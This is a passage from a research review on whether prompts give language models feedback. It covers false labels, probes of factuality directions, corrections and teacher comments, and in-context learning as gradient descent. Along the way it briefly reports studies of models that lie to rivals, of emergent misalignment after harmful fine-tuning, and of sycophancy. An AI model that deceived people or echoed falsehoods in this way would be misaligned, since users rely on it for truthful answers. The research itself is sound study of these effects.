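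With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with true ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 examples as with none, so it was following the permutation and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues got a provisional answer from each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations, a method called the logit lens. In the early layers, true and false examples led to similar accuracy. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise if the labels were true and fall if they were false. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with true labels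 only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, the largest model, where removing the late layers raised accuracy with permuted labels by less than one point.

Most of the damage in GPT-J came from attention heads. Removing only the late heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They scored each head by

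(attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

Halawi and colleagues scored attention heads on a toy task in which the model sorted objects into plants, sports and animals. If the prompt had labelled tomato, garlic and kale "sport", a high-scoring head would attend to those three labels when the model reached "beet", and would make "sport" a more probable answer. They call these false induction heads.

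Setting the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero reduced the gap in accuracy between true and false prompts by an average of 38.9% across the fourteen datasets, with very little effect on accuracy when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The five heads were chosen on the toy task, so the result also shows that the same heads copy labels in quite different tasks.

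Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. Their results support the first part, since the middle layers give better answers than the last. But the heads need not detect false labels. Their score depends on the class of each example, not on whether its label is true, so they may be doing the same kind of lookup that Gao and Gao traced with arbitrary labels. When the labels are true, the model doesn't need these heads because it already learned to classify the text during pretraining. The five heads also account for well under half of the gap.

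Permuted labels, like the rotated colour names, might only give familiar words a new use. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing the two sentiment labels with "A" and "B". The middle layers did better than guessing with permuted sentiment words but not with "A" and "B", so at that stage the model must have been using the ordinary meanings of the words.

### Newer models and their own mistakes

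Newer, larger models also copy errors, as small models from 2023 did. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems for which the conversation already contained an uncorrected wrong answer, either suggested by the user or presented as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding, often because the model repeated the wrong answer. Models could be misled even by errors they would not have made themselves. When a model always solved a spatial problem correctly on its own, the experimenters used a random whole number between 0 and 100 as the wrong answer.

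Some models resist false answers in a prompt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. The prompt listed words with a number for each, and at every turn the model was given a word and had to add its number to the total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. They marked a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. But models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected.

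That is encouraging for anyone who hopes models will treat labels critically, but arithmetic is a favourable case because the prompt contains everything needed to check a total. A model can check an answer like "Cusco" only against what it learned in training.

### A factuality direction that flips

Researchers commonly use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to test whether false answers change how the model represents facts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones. They then applied the probes to answers to exam questions from 57 subjects, using prompts that began with either five correct examples or two correct and three incorrect ones. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well in both conditions, so the three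 false examples left this model's representation of truth largely intact.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that other contexts can reverse how a model represents true and false answers. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned, 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions about the model's identity and about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find the direction in activation space that best separated true answers from false ones.

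The further an answer's activations lie along this direction, the higher its factuality score, φ. For a set of questions q, each with a true answer a⁺ and a false answer a⁻, the team calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that the true answers score higher overall. A negative one means that the false answers do.

The first test used a short conversation in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every correct answer. Two scripted examples follow, one of which affirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly reduced the separation between true and false answers to new science questions, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped. However, the user had requested the false answers, so the test did not cover unmarked errors. The direction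 used to separate true from false answers might also have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, the team refitted the direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to pick out the true answer in each.

The team used this more robust direction with two longer conversations that Gemma had not produced. One, published by Shanahan and Singler, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The team inserted each conversation as though Gemma had produced it, then added a question and measured the activations for each answer. In both cases, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation.

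The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The result for chakras is the more telling one, because it is open to dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are factual.

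Several variations help show what caused the flip. The result was similar when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker flip, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. The representations changed far less when the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. In a scripted argument between a language model that claimed to be conscious and one that denied it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

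Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its answer one way. They fitted a new direction just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Without a conversation, pushing along this direction made "yes" more likely, as they expected. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation. A vector that makes a model affirm something in one context may therefore make it deny the same thing in another, so testing the vector in one long conversation does not establish its effect in the next.

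These conversations differ from a few-shot prompt in length and form, and the team tested only a few of them. The team also measured factuality after the answer was in the text, so the experiment does not show that the flipped representation caused the model's false answers.

### Whether falsehood spreads to other subjects

If false answers about capitals also made a model answer chemistry questions wrongly, the labels would be affecting something more general than its answers about capitals. There is reason to expect some effect across subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the preceding text is true. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators were certain about had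 not happened. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

They built a simple version of this situation. Each training text contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a city after a country. With probability ρ both attributes were true, and otherwise both were random. A model that uses the first pair to work out which kind of text it is in can predict the second attribute better. With a very large number of possible attributes, the gain in bits is

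H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is largest, at one bit, when half the texts are true.

A one-layer model trained on such texts learned to compare each label with the answer it had memorised. The activations came to include a term of the form

β₁u(memorised answer) − β₂u(label)

where u is the vector for an answer and the βs are positive numbers. When the label is true, the two parts largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales all its vectors to the same length, which magnifies whatever else the short vector contains and makes the model more confident of the next true answer. After a false label, the prediction is flatter.

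This step compares a label with the model's own answer, which the lookup in Gao and Gao's models did not do. In that respect, the label works as feedback. But the model uses a mismatch to estimate whether the rest of the text will be true, not to correct what it has memorised about the first subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in Llama 3 8B, but did not show that large models use the same mechanism. They gave the model sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the right answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Pushing along the direction from false to true statements tended to raise that probability again. All the sentences concerned the same relation, and Ravfogel and colleagues left generalisation between relations to future work.

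Lampinen and colleagues' table provides the best evidence on distant subjects. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. Its accuracy on questions about its own identity fell in between, perhaps because the model in that conversation had claimed to be a god. On opposite day, when the instruction covered every question, accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%. False answers seem to extend to other subjects about as far as the context implies they should. Neither test used a list of unmarked false answers in one subject followed by questions in another, which would test this directly.

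Training can spread falsehood much more widely than a prompt does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They used probes to score statements from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). In Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. The model also defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Prompts that gave the model a historical persona, including some with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, changed its representation of truth very little.

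### Revised belief or a record of the text

When a factuality direction flips, the model may have revised what it takes to be true, or it may be tracking what the current text, or the character it is playing, treats as true. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both examples and steering as changing a model's beliefs. But Lampinen and colleagues summarise these as beliefs about hidden concepts that may be at work in the context. Such beliefs could change without the model revising what it takes to be true, just as someone can decide that a speaker is lying without changing their mind about the subject.

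Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role, and their variations support it. A change of mind should not reverse every time the other side of an argument speaks, and one added exchange is unlikely to undo it. Yet when the team appended a turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin moved substantially back towards the true answers. The stories show that false content does not shift the margin away from the true answers unless the model appears to have asserted it.

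Alternatively, the probe may never have been measuring truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

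Jayabahu tested such a probe on a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 that always lied to rivals. The score was how often the probe ranked a randomly chosen case with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0, so chance was 0.5. The probe scored 0.006, an almost perfect reversal that could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had replaced the truth with a lie. But a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true bit can still be present when another probe reads it backwards. The second probe had more training data and may have been reading a stored copy of the bit from the prompt, so its score does not show that the model used the bit.

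Lampinen and colleagues partly guarded against this by including opposite-day prompts when they fitted their direction. The direction could still separate truth from expected answers in those prompts but fail to do so in a conversation about chakras. A stricter test would train a probe on questions with known answers inside many such conversations, then try it on new ones. If the probe recovered the true answers, something other than the model's knowledge of the facts would have changed in the flip. A failure would be harder to interpret, since another probe might succeed.

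Any such test needs a control for irrelevant text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that an unrelated sentence could have about as much effect as a relevant one on a probe's truth score for a statement, at least when they had trained the probe on statements without context. They also tested whether a model treats an earlier assertion as true or relies on its own estimate of whether it is true. In its later layers, an instruction-tuned model treated the prompt's assertions as true to a greater degree than the untuned version did. Labels, whether true or false, may therefore have more influence on the instruction-tuned models that people use.

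Behaviour can also help to distinguish the two readings. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models on claims they had just made, and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. A model fine-tuned to speak as historical figures defended its character's outdated beliefs only 14.2% of the time. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character, which would be unlikely if it had adopted the belief.

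The same approach would work for the capitals prompt. If "Cusco" had changed a model's information about Peru, the model should also change its answer about the altitude of Peru's capital, since Cusco is high in the Andes and Lima is on the coast. That change would not explain a wrong answer about Mongolia's capital. If the model had only picked up the pattern of false capitals in the text, it should name the wrong Mongolian city but could still give Lima's altitude when asked outside the quiz. Ravfogel and colleagues' result fits the second pattern, because a false sentence about one person's language is no evidence about another's.

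On that reading, a label gives the model information about the text it appears in. The reading would still help Coelho Mollo and Millière with the problem raised by the rotated colour names, where a model following false examples seemed to make no mistake. If the true answer remains available inside the model while it outputs a false one, the output is an error by a standard the model acquired in training rather than from the labels.

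## Whether models improve when answers are marked right or wrong

A prompt can also mark an answer as false, such as "Cusco" in reply to "What is the capital of Peru?" A verdict on the model's own answer counts as feedback, so the claim that prompts supply feedback is most plausible for marked answers. The table shows the four main ways researchers have marked answers, using this question as the example.

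| Signal | What the prompt adds | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer beside the right one | Incorrect: Cusco. Correct: Lima. | Whoever prepared the examples |
| Verdict | Answer: Cusco. Incorrect. | The model |
| Correction | First answer: Cusco. Correct answer: Lima. | The model |
| Explanation | Answer: Cusco. That was the Inca capital. Today's capital is on the coast. | The model |

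A correction responds to something the model did, unlike a prepared pair of answers, even when the two contain the same words. The explanation narrows the choice of city without revealing the answer.

### Wrong answers beside right ones

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on four sets of mathematics problems in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. One version gave only correct step-by-step solutions, a second put a wrong solution before each correct one, and a third also explained the mistake. The wrong solutions came from older, weaker models. After the examples, the model had to solve a new problem, repair a wrong solution, or judge whether a solution or a single step was right.

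Prompts with both wrong and right solutions beat prompts with only right ones in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and prompts with explanations in 88%. When the model had to solve a new problem, the average gains were small, at 1.6 points over right solutions alone and 1.9 points over explanations. When it had to repair a solution, they were 4.4 and 2.2 points respectively.

Wrong solutions also make a prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues tried fourteen correct solutions, which took up about as much space as eight pairs. The pairs still did better in over 80% of cases, but the extra correct solutions sometimes produced most of the gain. Command R+, a model with about 100 billion weights, solved 69.7% of a set of grade-school problems after eight correct solutions, 77.2% after fourteen, and 79.9% after eight pairs. The smaller Command R did slightly worse with pairs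 (60.5%) than with eight correct solutions (63.1%).

The reasons the models gave when judging solutions are better evidence that they used the contrast between correct and wrong ones. Four people rated 300 of these reasons from 0 to 2 without knowing which kind of prompt had produced each one. The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt showed only correct solutions, 0.98 when it showed pairs of correct and wrong solutions, and 1.01 when it showed pairs with written explanations. The models learned what to look for in a wrong solution almost as well from pairs alone as from pairs with explanations.

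None of these prompts contained feedback on the tested model's own work. None swapped the "Incorrect" and "Correct" marks either, a test that would show whether the models relied on the marks or identified the better solution without them.

### Verdicts and scores

In-context reinforcement learning is learning from rewards that appear in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. The simplest reward is a verdict of right or wrong. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn to classify text from these verdicts alone. In one task, the model chose one of 77 labels for each of 10,000 messages from bank customers. A program compared each choice with the true label and stored the message, choice and verdict for use in later prompts. When the choice was wrong, the program did not give the model the correct label.

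Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy on this task when each prompt contained a random tenth of its correct answers and no wrong ones. The models did not learn effectively when the prompts contained every recent answer, marked right or wrong. They learned something from a random sample that included wrong answers, but less than from a sample of only correct ones.

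The models needed the verdicts to improve much. When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted them, accuracy hardly rose above its starting point. They also replaced the label names with meaningless codes. On a task with 150 labels, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy then rose from 0.8% to 27.6% with verdicts and did not improve without them.

But the program acted on the verdicts, not the model. The model guessed the labels, and the program discarded the wrong answers, leaving a list of correct examples much like an ordinary few-shot prompt. This is trial and selection, judged against the true label of each message. But it selects examples for a prompt, and those examples could help the model even if the word "correct" had no effect on it.

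Wrong answers may teach little partly because a verdict on them contains little information. If all 77 labels are equally likely beforehand, the two verdicts are worth

- "correct": log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits
- "incorrect": log₂ (77/76) ≈ 0.02 bits

With only two labels, marking an answer "incorrect" would identify the right answer as surely as marking it "correct" does. But the calculation does not explain why including wrong answers did harm, since a learner could ignore them.

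Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, offer a likely reason, which is that the model copies earlier answers even when they are scored badly. They had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs for problems it had already attempted. Putting ten of its earlier programs in the prompt raised the share of new programs that matched one of the ten from 16.3% to 34.3%. The share that matched the worst of the ten rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and was still 2.5% when that program's true, low score was attached. Neither giving every program a score of zero nor telling the model to try something different had much effect on copying.

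The scores made the model more likely to repeat good programs and less likely to repeat bad ones. But the largest effect of a score on a program's log probability was only about 14% of the effect of showing the program at all. So showing a model its mistake makes it more likely to repeat it, and a bad score only slightly offsets this.

Kwon and colleagues also gave six models prompts containing earlier attempts with true, flipped or random scores. The attempts brought no improvement in 213 of the 360 pairings of a model with a problem. They helped in another 133, but true scores were no better than false ones. The improvement depended on true scores in only 14.

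This seems to contradict Monea and colleagues, who found no learning when answers were not marked right or wrong, but the difference between the tasks explains it. A model sorting new messages under 77 labels can't use its old guesses without knowing which were right, but an old program may contain usable material for another attempt at the same problem, whatever its score. The model probably did not use that material in detail, however, since shuffling the programs' lines left them about as useful. Kwon and colleagues compare this with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels reduced performance only slightly.

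Scores mattered more in other experiments. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave GPT-4.1 puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. They added each attempt and its scores to the prompt, and alternately asked the model to try something new and to build on its best attempts. After 50 attempts it had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when its attempts were independent. It did worse when they set all the scores to zero.

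However, GPT-4.1 supplied those scores itself by judging how promising each step was. The gain shows that a model can use numbers in its prompt, but these numbers contained no new information about the puzzles. A second experiment, by Song and colleagues, is more relevant to feedback about the world. They had a model write abstracts for scientific papers published after its training ended, and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The attempts kept improving over 200 rounds, while methods based on repeated sampling or self-criticism soon levelled off. These scores came from text the model had never seen, and they changed what it wrote next.

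Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, measured the effect of scores on probabilities. They showed models eight of their own outputs for a task x, each with its score, and calculated how much more probable each output yᵢ became with this list C in the prompt:

Δ log p(yᵢ) = log p(yᵢ | x, C) − log p(yᵢ | x)

Outputs with higher scores tended to gain more. In a task based on grade-school mathematics, the rank correlation between score and gain was 0.52 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 0.74 for Llama 3 with 70 billion. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlation to about zero.

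A rank correlation measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is, so this result is compatible with the small shifts that Kwon and colleagues found. The order of the outputs may also have contributed to the result. Kaneko and Baldwin listed them from lowest to highest score. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the model reproduced the best program more often when it was moved to the end of the prompt (13.2%, up from 3.0%). The shuffling rules out this explanation only if the outputs stayed in their original order and the comparison used their original scores.

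In the later work, models do respond to scores, and some improve over many attempts at one problem. But Kwon and colleagues' tests suggest that the score often contributes little to this improvement in small and medium-sized models. They tested no model known to have more than 100 billion weights, so the largest models may respond more strongly to scores.

### Corrections of the model's own labels

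Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, expected corrections, which contain the right answer, to help more than verdicts, but found the opposite. They tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights on 17 classification datasets. For each prompt, they chose eight labelled examples and had the model predict each one's label from the other seven. The new prompt then listed each text with the model's prediction and the correct label, followed by the text to classify and the model's first answer. The model had to supply the correct label.

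They varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, which have two labels, and on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in fourteen categories. The "ordinary" columns show results for prompts that had the same texts and correct labels but not the model's predictions. Scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight.

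| Examples the model had got wrong | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, with corrections | DBpedia, ordinary | DBpedia, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| All | 86.0 | 12.9 | 78.8 | 12.8 |

The model's score of 12.9 on the film reviews is close to what it would get if it always changed its first answer. With two labels, that would make every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so a first score of 86 would become about 14. The same arithmetic fits Qwen2.5's drop from 90.2 to 9.8 on a second set of film reviews and Llama 3.1's drop from 91.1 to 8.0 on customer reviews. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that corrections confuse the models, but a confused model would be guessing and would score about 50.

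On this reading, the models learned from the corrections that the first answer is always wrong, which was true in those prompts because the experimenters had picked the examples that way. When none of the examples needed correcting, the models learned to keep the first answer, which explains the identical scores in the top row. Both policies follow the relation between the two labels in the prompt, and neither requires the model to reconsider the text. The models again adjusted to a pattern in their examples instead of to the facts that the examples were supposed to convey.

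DBpedia is a partial exception. When half or three-quarters of the examples needed correcting, corrections raised Llama's score by about 4 to 5 points, and Qwen2.5 improved as well. A model that changes its answer on DBpedia still has to choose among thirteen other categories, and the corrections may have shown which categories it tended to mix up.

The experiments with flipped labels left open whether models learn by comparing labels with their own predictions. If they did, examples they had misclassified should teach them the most. In the ordinary columns, prompts made of such examples brought no consistent improvement across the 17 datasets, and some models did slightly worse with them. This is evidence against ordinary labels working as hidden feedback, but it is not decisive, because texts that a model misclassifies may also be unusual or badly labelled.

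### Explanations from a teacher

An explanation can identify what went wrong without giving the answer, so the model still has to work out the answer itself. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of feedback in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). A "student" model attempted a hard problem and a program checked its answer. If the answer was wrong, a "teacher" model with access to the solution or to hidden test results wrote a comment, and the student tried again. The teacher could be the same model as the student, since its advantage came from the extra information. Automatic checks found that the teacher had apparently revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

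Three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, among the leading models of 2025, were tested on mathematics, abstract puzzles, programming and general reasoning. All of them solved more problems with further comments, but still left many unsolved. Larger models improved more, and GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even where the two had started at nearly the same level. In one transcript, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer twice after specific objections to its solution of an equation, the second time without any reasoning. *Feedback Friction (2025)* reports similar resistance in models such as Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. It rules out the models' confidence, familiarity with the data and complexity of the reasoning as causes, and finds that changing how the models sample answers helps only modestly.

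Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such dialogues about mathematics. The student got a reward if it reached the right answer within the permitted number of attempts, and training adjusted the weights accordingly. On a hard mathematics test with a teacher, the trained Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement extended to subjects outside its training:

| Test with a teacher's comments | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
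|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The middle column shows results for a model that had practised mathematics without a teacher. It barely improved on these tests, so the gains came from practice at using comments, not just from more practice at mathematics. The dialogues also helped on most of ten other tasks that involved no teacher, such as solving a maze, although performance on a code-editing task fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

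Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the teacher would write. It could then criticise its own attempts without access to the solution, and it did better that way than with the real teacher. This complicates the idea that the comments supplied missing information. In these tasks, the model apparently already had much of the ability it needed, and the comments helped by getting it to re-examine its attempts.

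### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

A developer can also write down the lessons from failures in a document that goes into every later prompt. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of this kind. An agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, works from a "playbook" of rules. When it fails, a second model reads the record of the attempt, writes a diagnosis, and then adds, removes or changes a rule in the playbook. In the experiments, the agents were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures and edited the playbook.

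After 30 rounds, the researchers tested the agents on new tasks. The full system raised Flash Lite's success rate on a set of coding tasks from 78.0% to 89.3%, and Nano's accuracy on web research from 40.7% to 51.3%. A simpler version, which learned from one failure at a time, lowered Nano's accuracy on a response-ranking task from 67.2% to 62.7%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the second model could compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. This is similar to the benefit of showing wrong solutions beside right ones.

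Vassilyev and colleagues compare the diagnosis to the gradient in ordinary training, but call the analogy "functional, not formal", since a diagnosis can be vague or mistaken in ways a gradient cannot. But their system is closer to selection than any few-shot prompt is, because it scores rules as helpful or harmful, and a rule can persist because of what it led the agent to do. On Garson's broad view of selection, such rules could acquire functions. A defender could add that the agent's activations inherit those functions, since a rule helps only by changing what the agent computes.

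This argument is stronger than the one from labelled examples, but it is about a different system. The playbook persists across prompts, a separate model edits it, and what stays in it depends on the outcomes of real attempts. A prompt that lists three countries and their capitals before asking about a fourth has none of these features.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because a model can learn more from a wrong answer in some tasks than in others. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem has several parts, most of which may be correct, so a model can compare it with a right solution to find where the reasoning went wrong. A wrong label for a film review has no parts to compare, so the model can learn from the correction only that the label changed. The tests also differed in that Alazraki and colleagues' models usually solved each new problem from scratch,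 while the models that received corrections had to decide whether to keep an existing answer, which encouraged them to adopt a rule about changing answers.

Verdicts worked well when software used them to remove the failures, and poorly when the model had to work out for itself what to avoid. Imitation explains both results, because a model that tends to repeat what is in its prompt does better when its prompt is full of successes. It also explains why Kwon and colleagues found far less copying when they replaced failed programs with written summaries of what had gone wrong, since the summaries gave the model no program to copy.

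Training also partly explains why earlier models used feedback poorly. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text, and repeating an earlier answer is often a good way to do that. Klissarov and colleagues' single-attempt training did little to teach models to revise their answers after criticism. Their results suggest that the poor use of feedback reflected a gap in training rather than a fixed limit on learning within a prompt.

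### What a trained ability implies

The need for training could be evidence against the argument about prompts. If a model's weights have to change thousands of times before it responds properly to a teacher, its ability to do so seems to come from the training. The prompt would then no more give the model world-involving functions than pressing a calculator's keys gives the calculator its ability to add.

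This argument would also imply that animals don't learn, because their ability to learn came from an earlier process too. Natural selection gave rats the capacity for conditioning, but Dretske still held that conditioning can give a rat's internal states new functions. Using a capacity can count as learning even if an earlier process produced that capacity. The transfer from mathematics to language puzzles also suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash acquired a general ability to use comments, but the content of each comment still had to come from the prompt.

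Conditioning changes the rat, and the change persists because the resulting behaviour brought food. A comment in a prompt also changes the student's next answer, but the student responds to comments because training favoured doing so. The results therefore support the claim that prompts can supply feedback, at least to a model trained to use it, but weaken the claim that this feedback is an independent source of functions. If some of the student's states have the function of using a comment to find the right answer, they have it because training rewarded right answers that followed comments.

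Training may not have conferred even that function. The teacher worked from the true solution, so following the teacher nearly always meant getting closer to the truth. Selection for one would look much like selection for the other, as with the frog whose signal could be about food or about small dark things. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training might encourage sycophancy. Including some teachers who were confidently wrong would separate following the teacher from getting closer to the truth, because the student would then earn its reward only by checking the comment against something else.

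## Whether in-context learning is a form of gradient descent

A model can respond to the examples and comments in its prompt without learning from them in a way that would give its states new functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière address this with their third premise, that the model's adjustment to its prompt is genuine learning because it amounts to optimisation. Their 2023 defence of it relied on research that likens a forward pass over examples to gradient descent.

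That research supports claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, could run gradient descent on its examples if its weights had suitable values. A stronger claim is that small transformers trained on regression problems do this, and the strongest is that large language models do it with text. Proving that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them, and results about regression may not hold for text.

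### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps to reduce the error, is easiest to follow in a model with a single weight w. This model predicts a label by multiplying the input x by w. For examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), a common measure of error is half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is the slope of this function:

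dL/dw = Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The part in brackets is the prediction for one example minus its label. A step of size η replaces w with w − η dL/dw. If w starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the bracket is just −yᵢ, so the first step gives

w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for a new input x_q is then

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

If each input is a list of numbers instead of one number, the dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The rest of the derivation is the same.

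Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.1 and the new input is 3. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10, so w becomes 1 and the prediction is 3. The rule that fits both examples exactly is w = 2, which predicts 6, so the first step covers half the distance. At the second step, the errors are −1 and −2 and the slope is −5, so w rises to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 6.

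### The same sum in an attention layer

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and uses the results as scores. It then adds up the values of those tokens, each multiplied by a number that depends on its score. Language models normally use softmax attention, which first turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Linear attention is a simpler version that uses the scores as they are:

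output = Σᵢ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

This sum has the same form as the one-step prediction. If each example's key is its input, its value is its label, and the query is the new input, the layer gets the prediction by multiplying the sum by η. In the numerical example, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The labels multiplied by their scores add up to 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and a tenth of that is 3, as before.

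von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weight matrices that make a linear attention layer do this for inputs and labels of any length. In their construction the layer also updates the examples, by subtracting from each label what the improved rule now predicts for it. The labels 2 and 4 therefore become 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind computes 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and adds it to the earlier prediction, which gives 4.5. That is the result of the second gradient step.

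In this construction, the first layer computes a sum of the labels in which examples that resemble the new input count for more. This is close to the lookup that Gao and Gao traced in language models. The layer does not compare the labels with anything, because the rule starts at zero and the "error" on each example is just its label with the sign reversed. The second layer works with the differences between labels and predictions, so there the labels correct a provisional answer. A network that ran several steps would therefore use labels in a way much closer to feedback than a network that ran only one.

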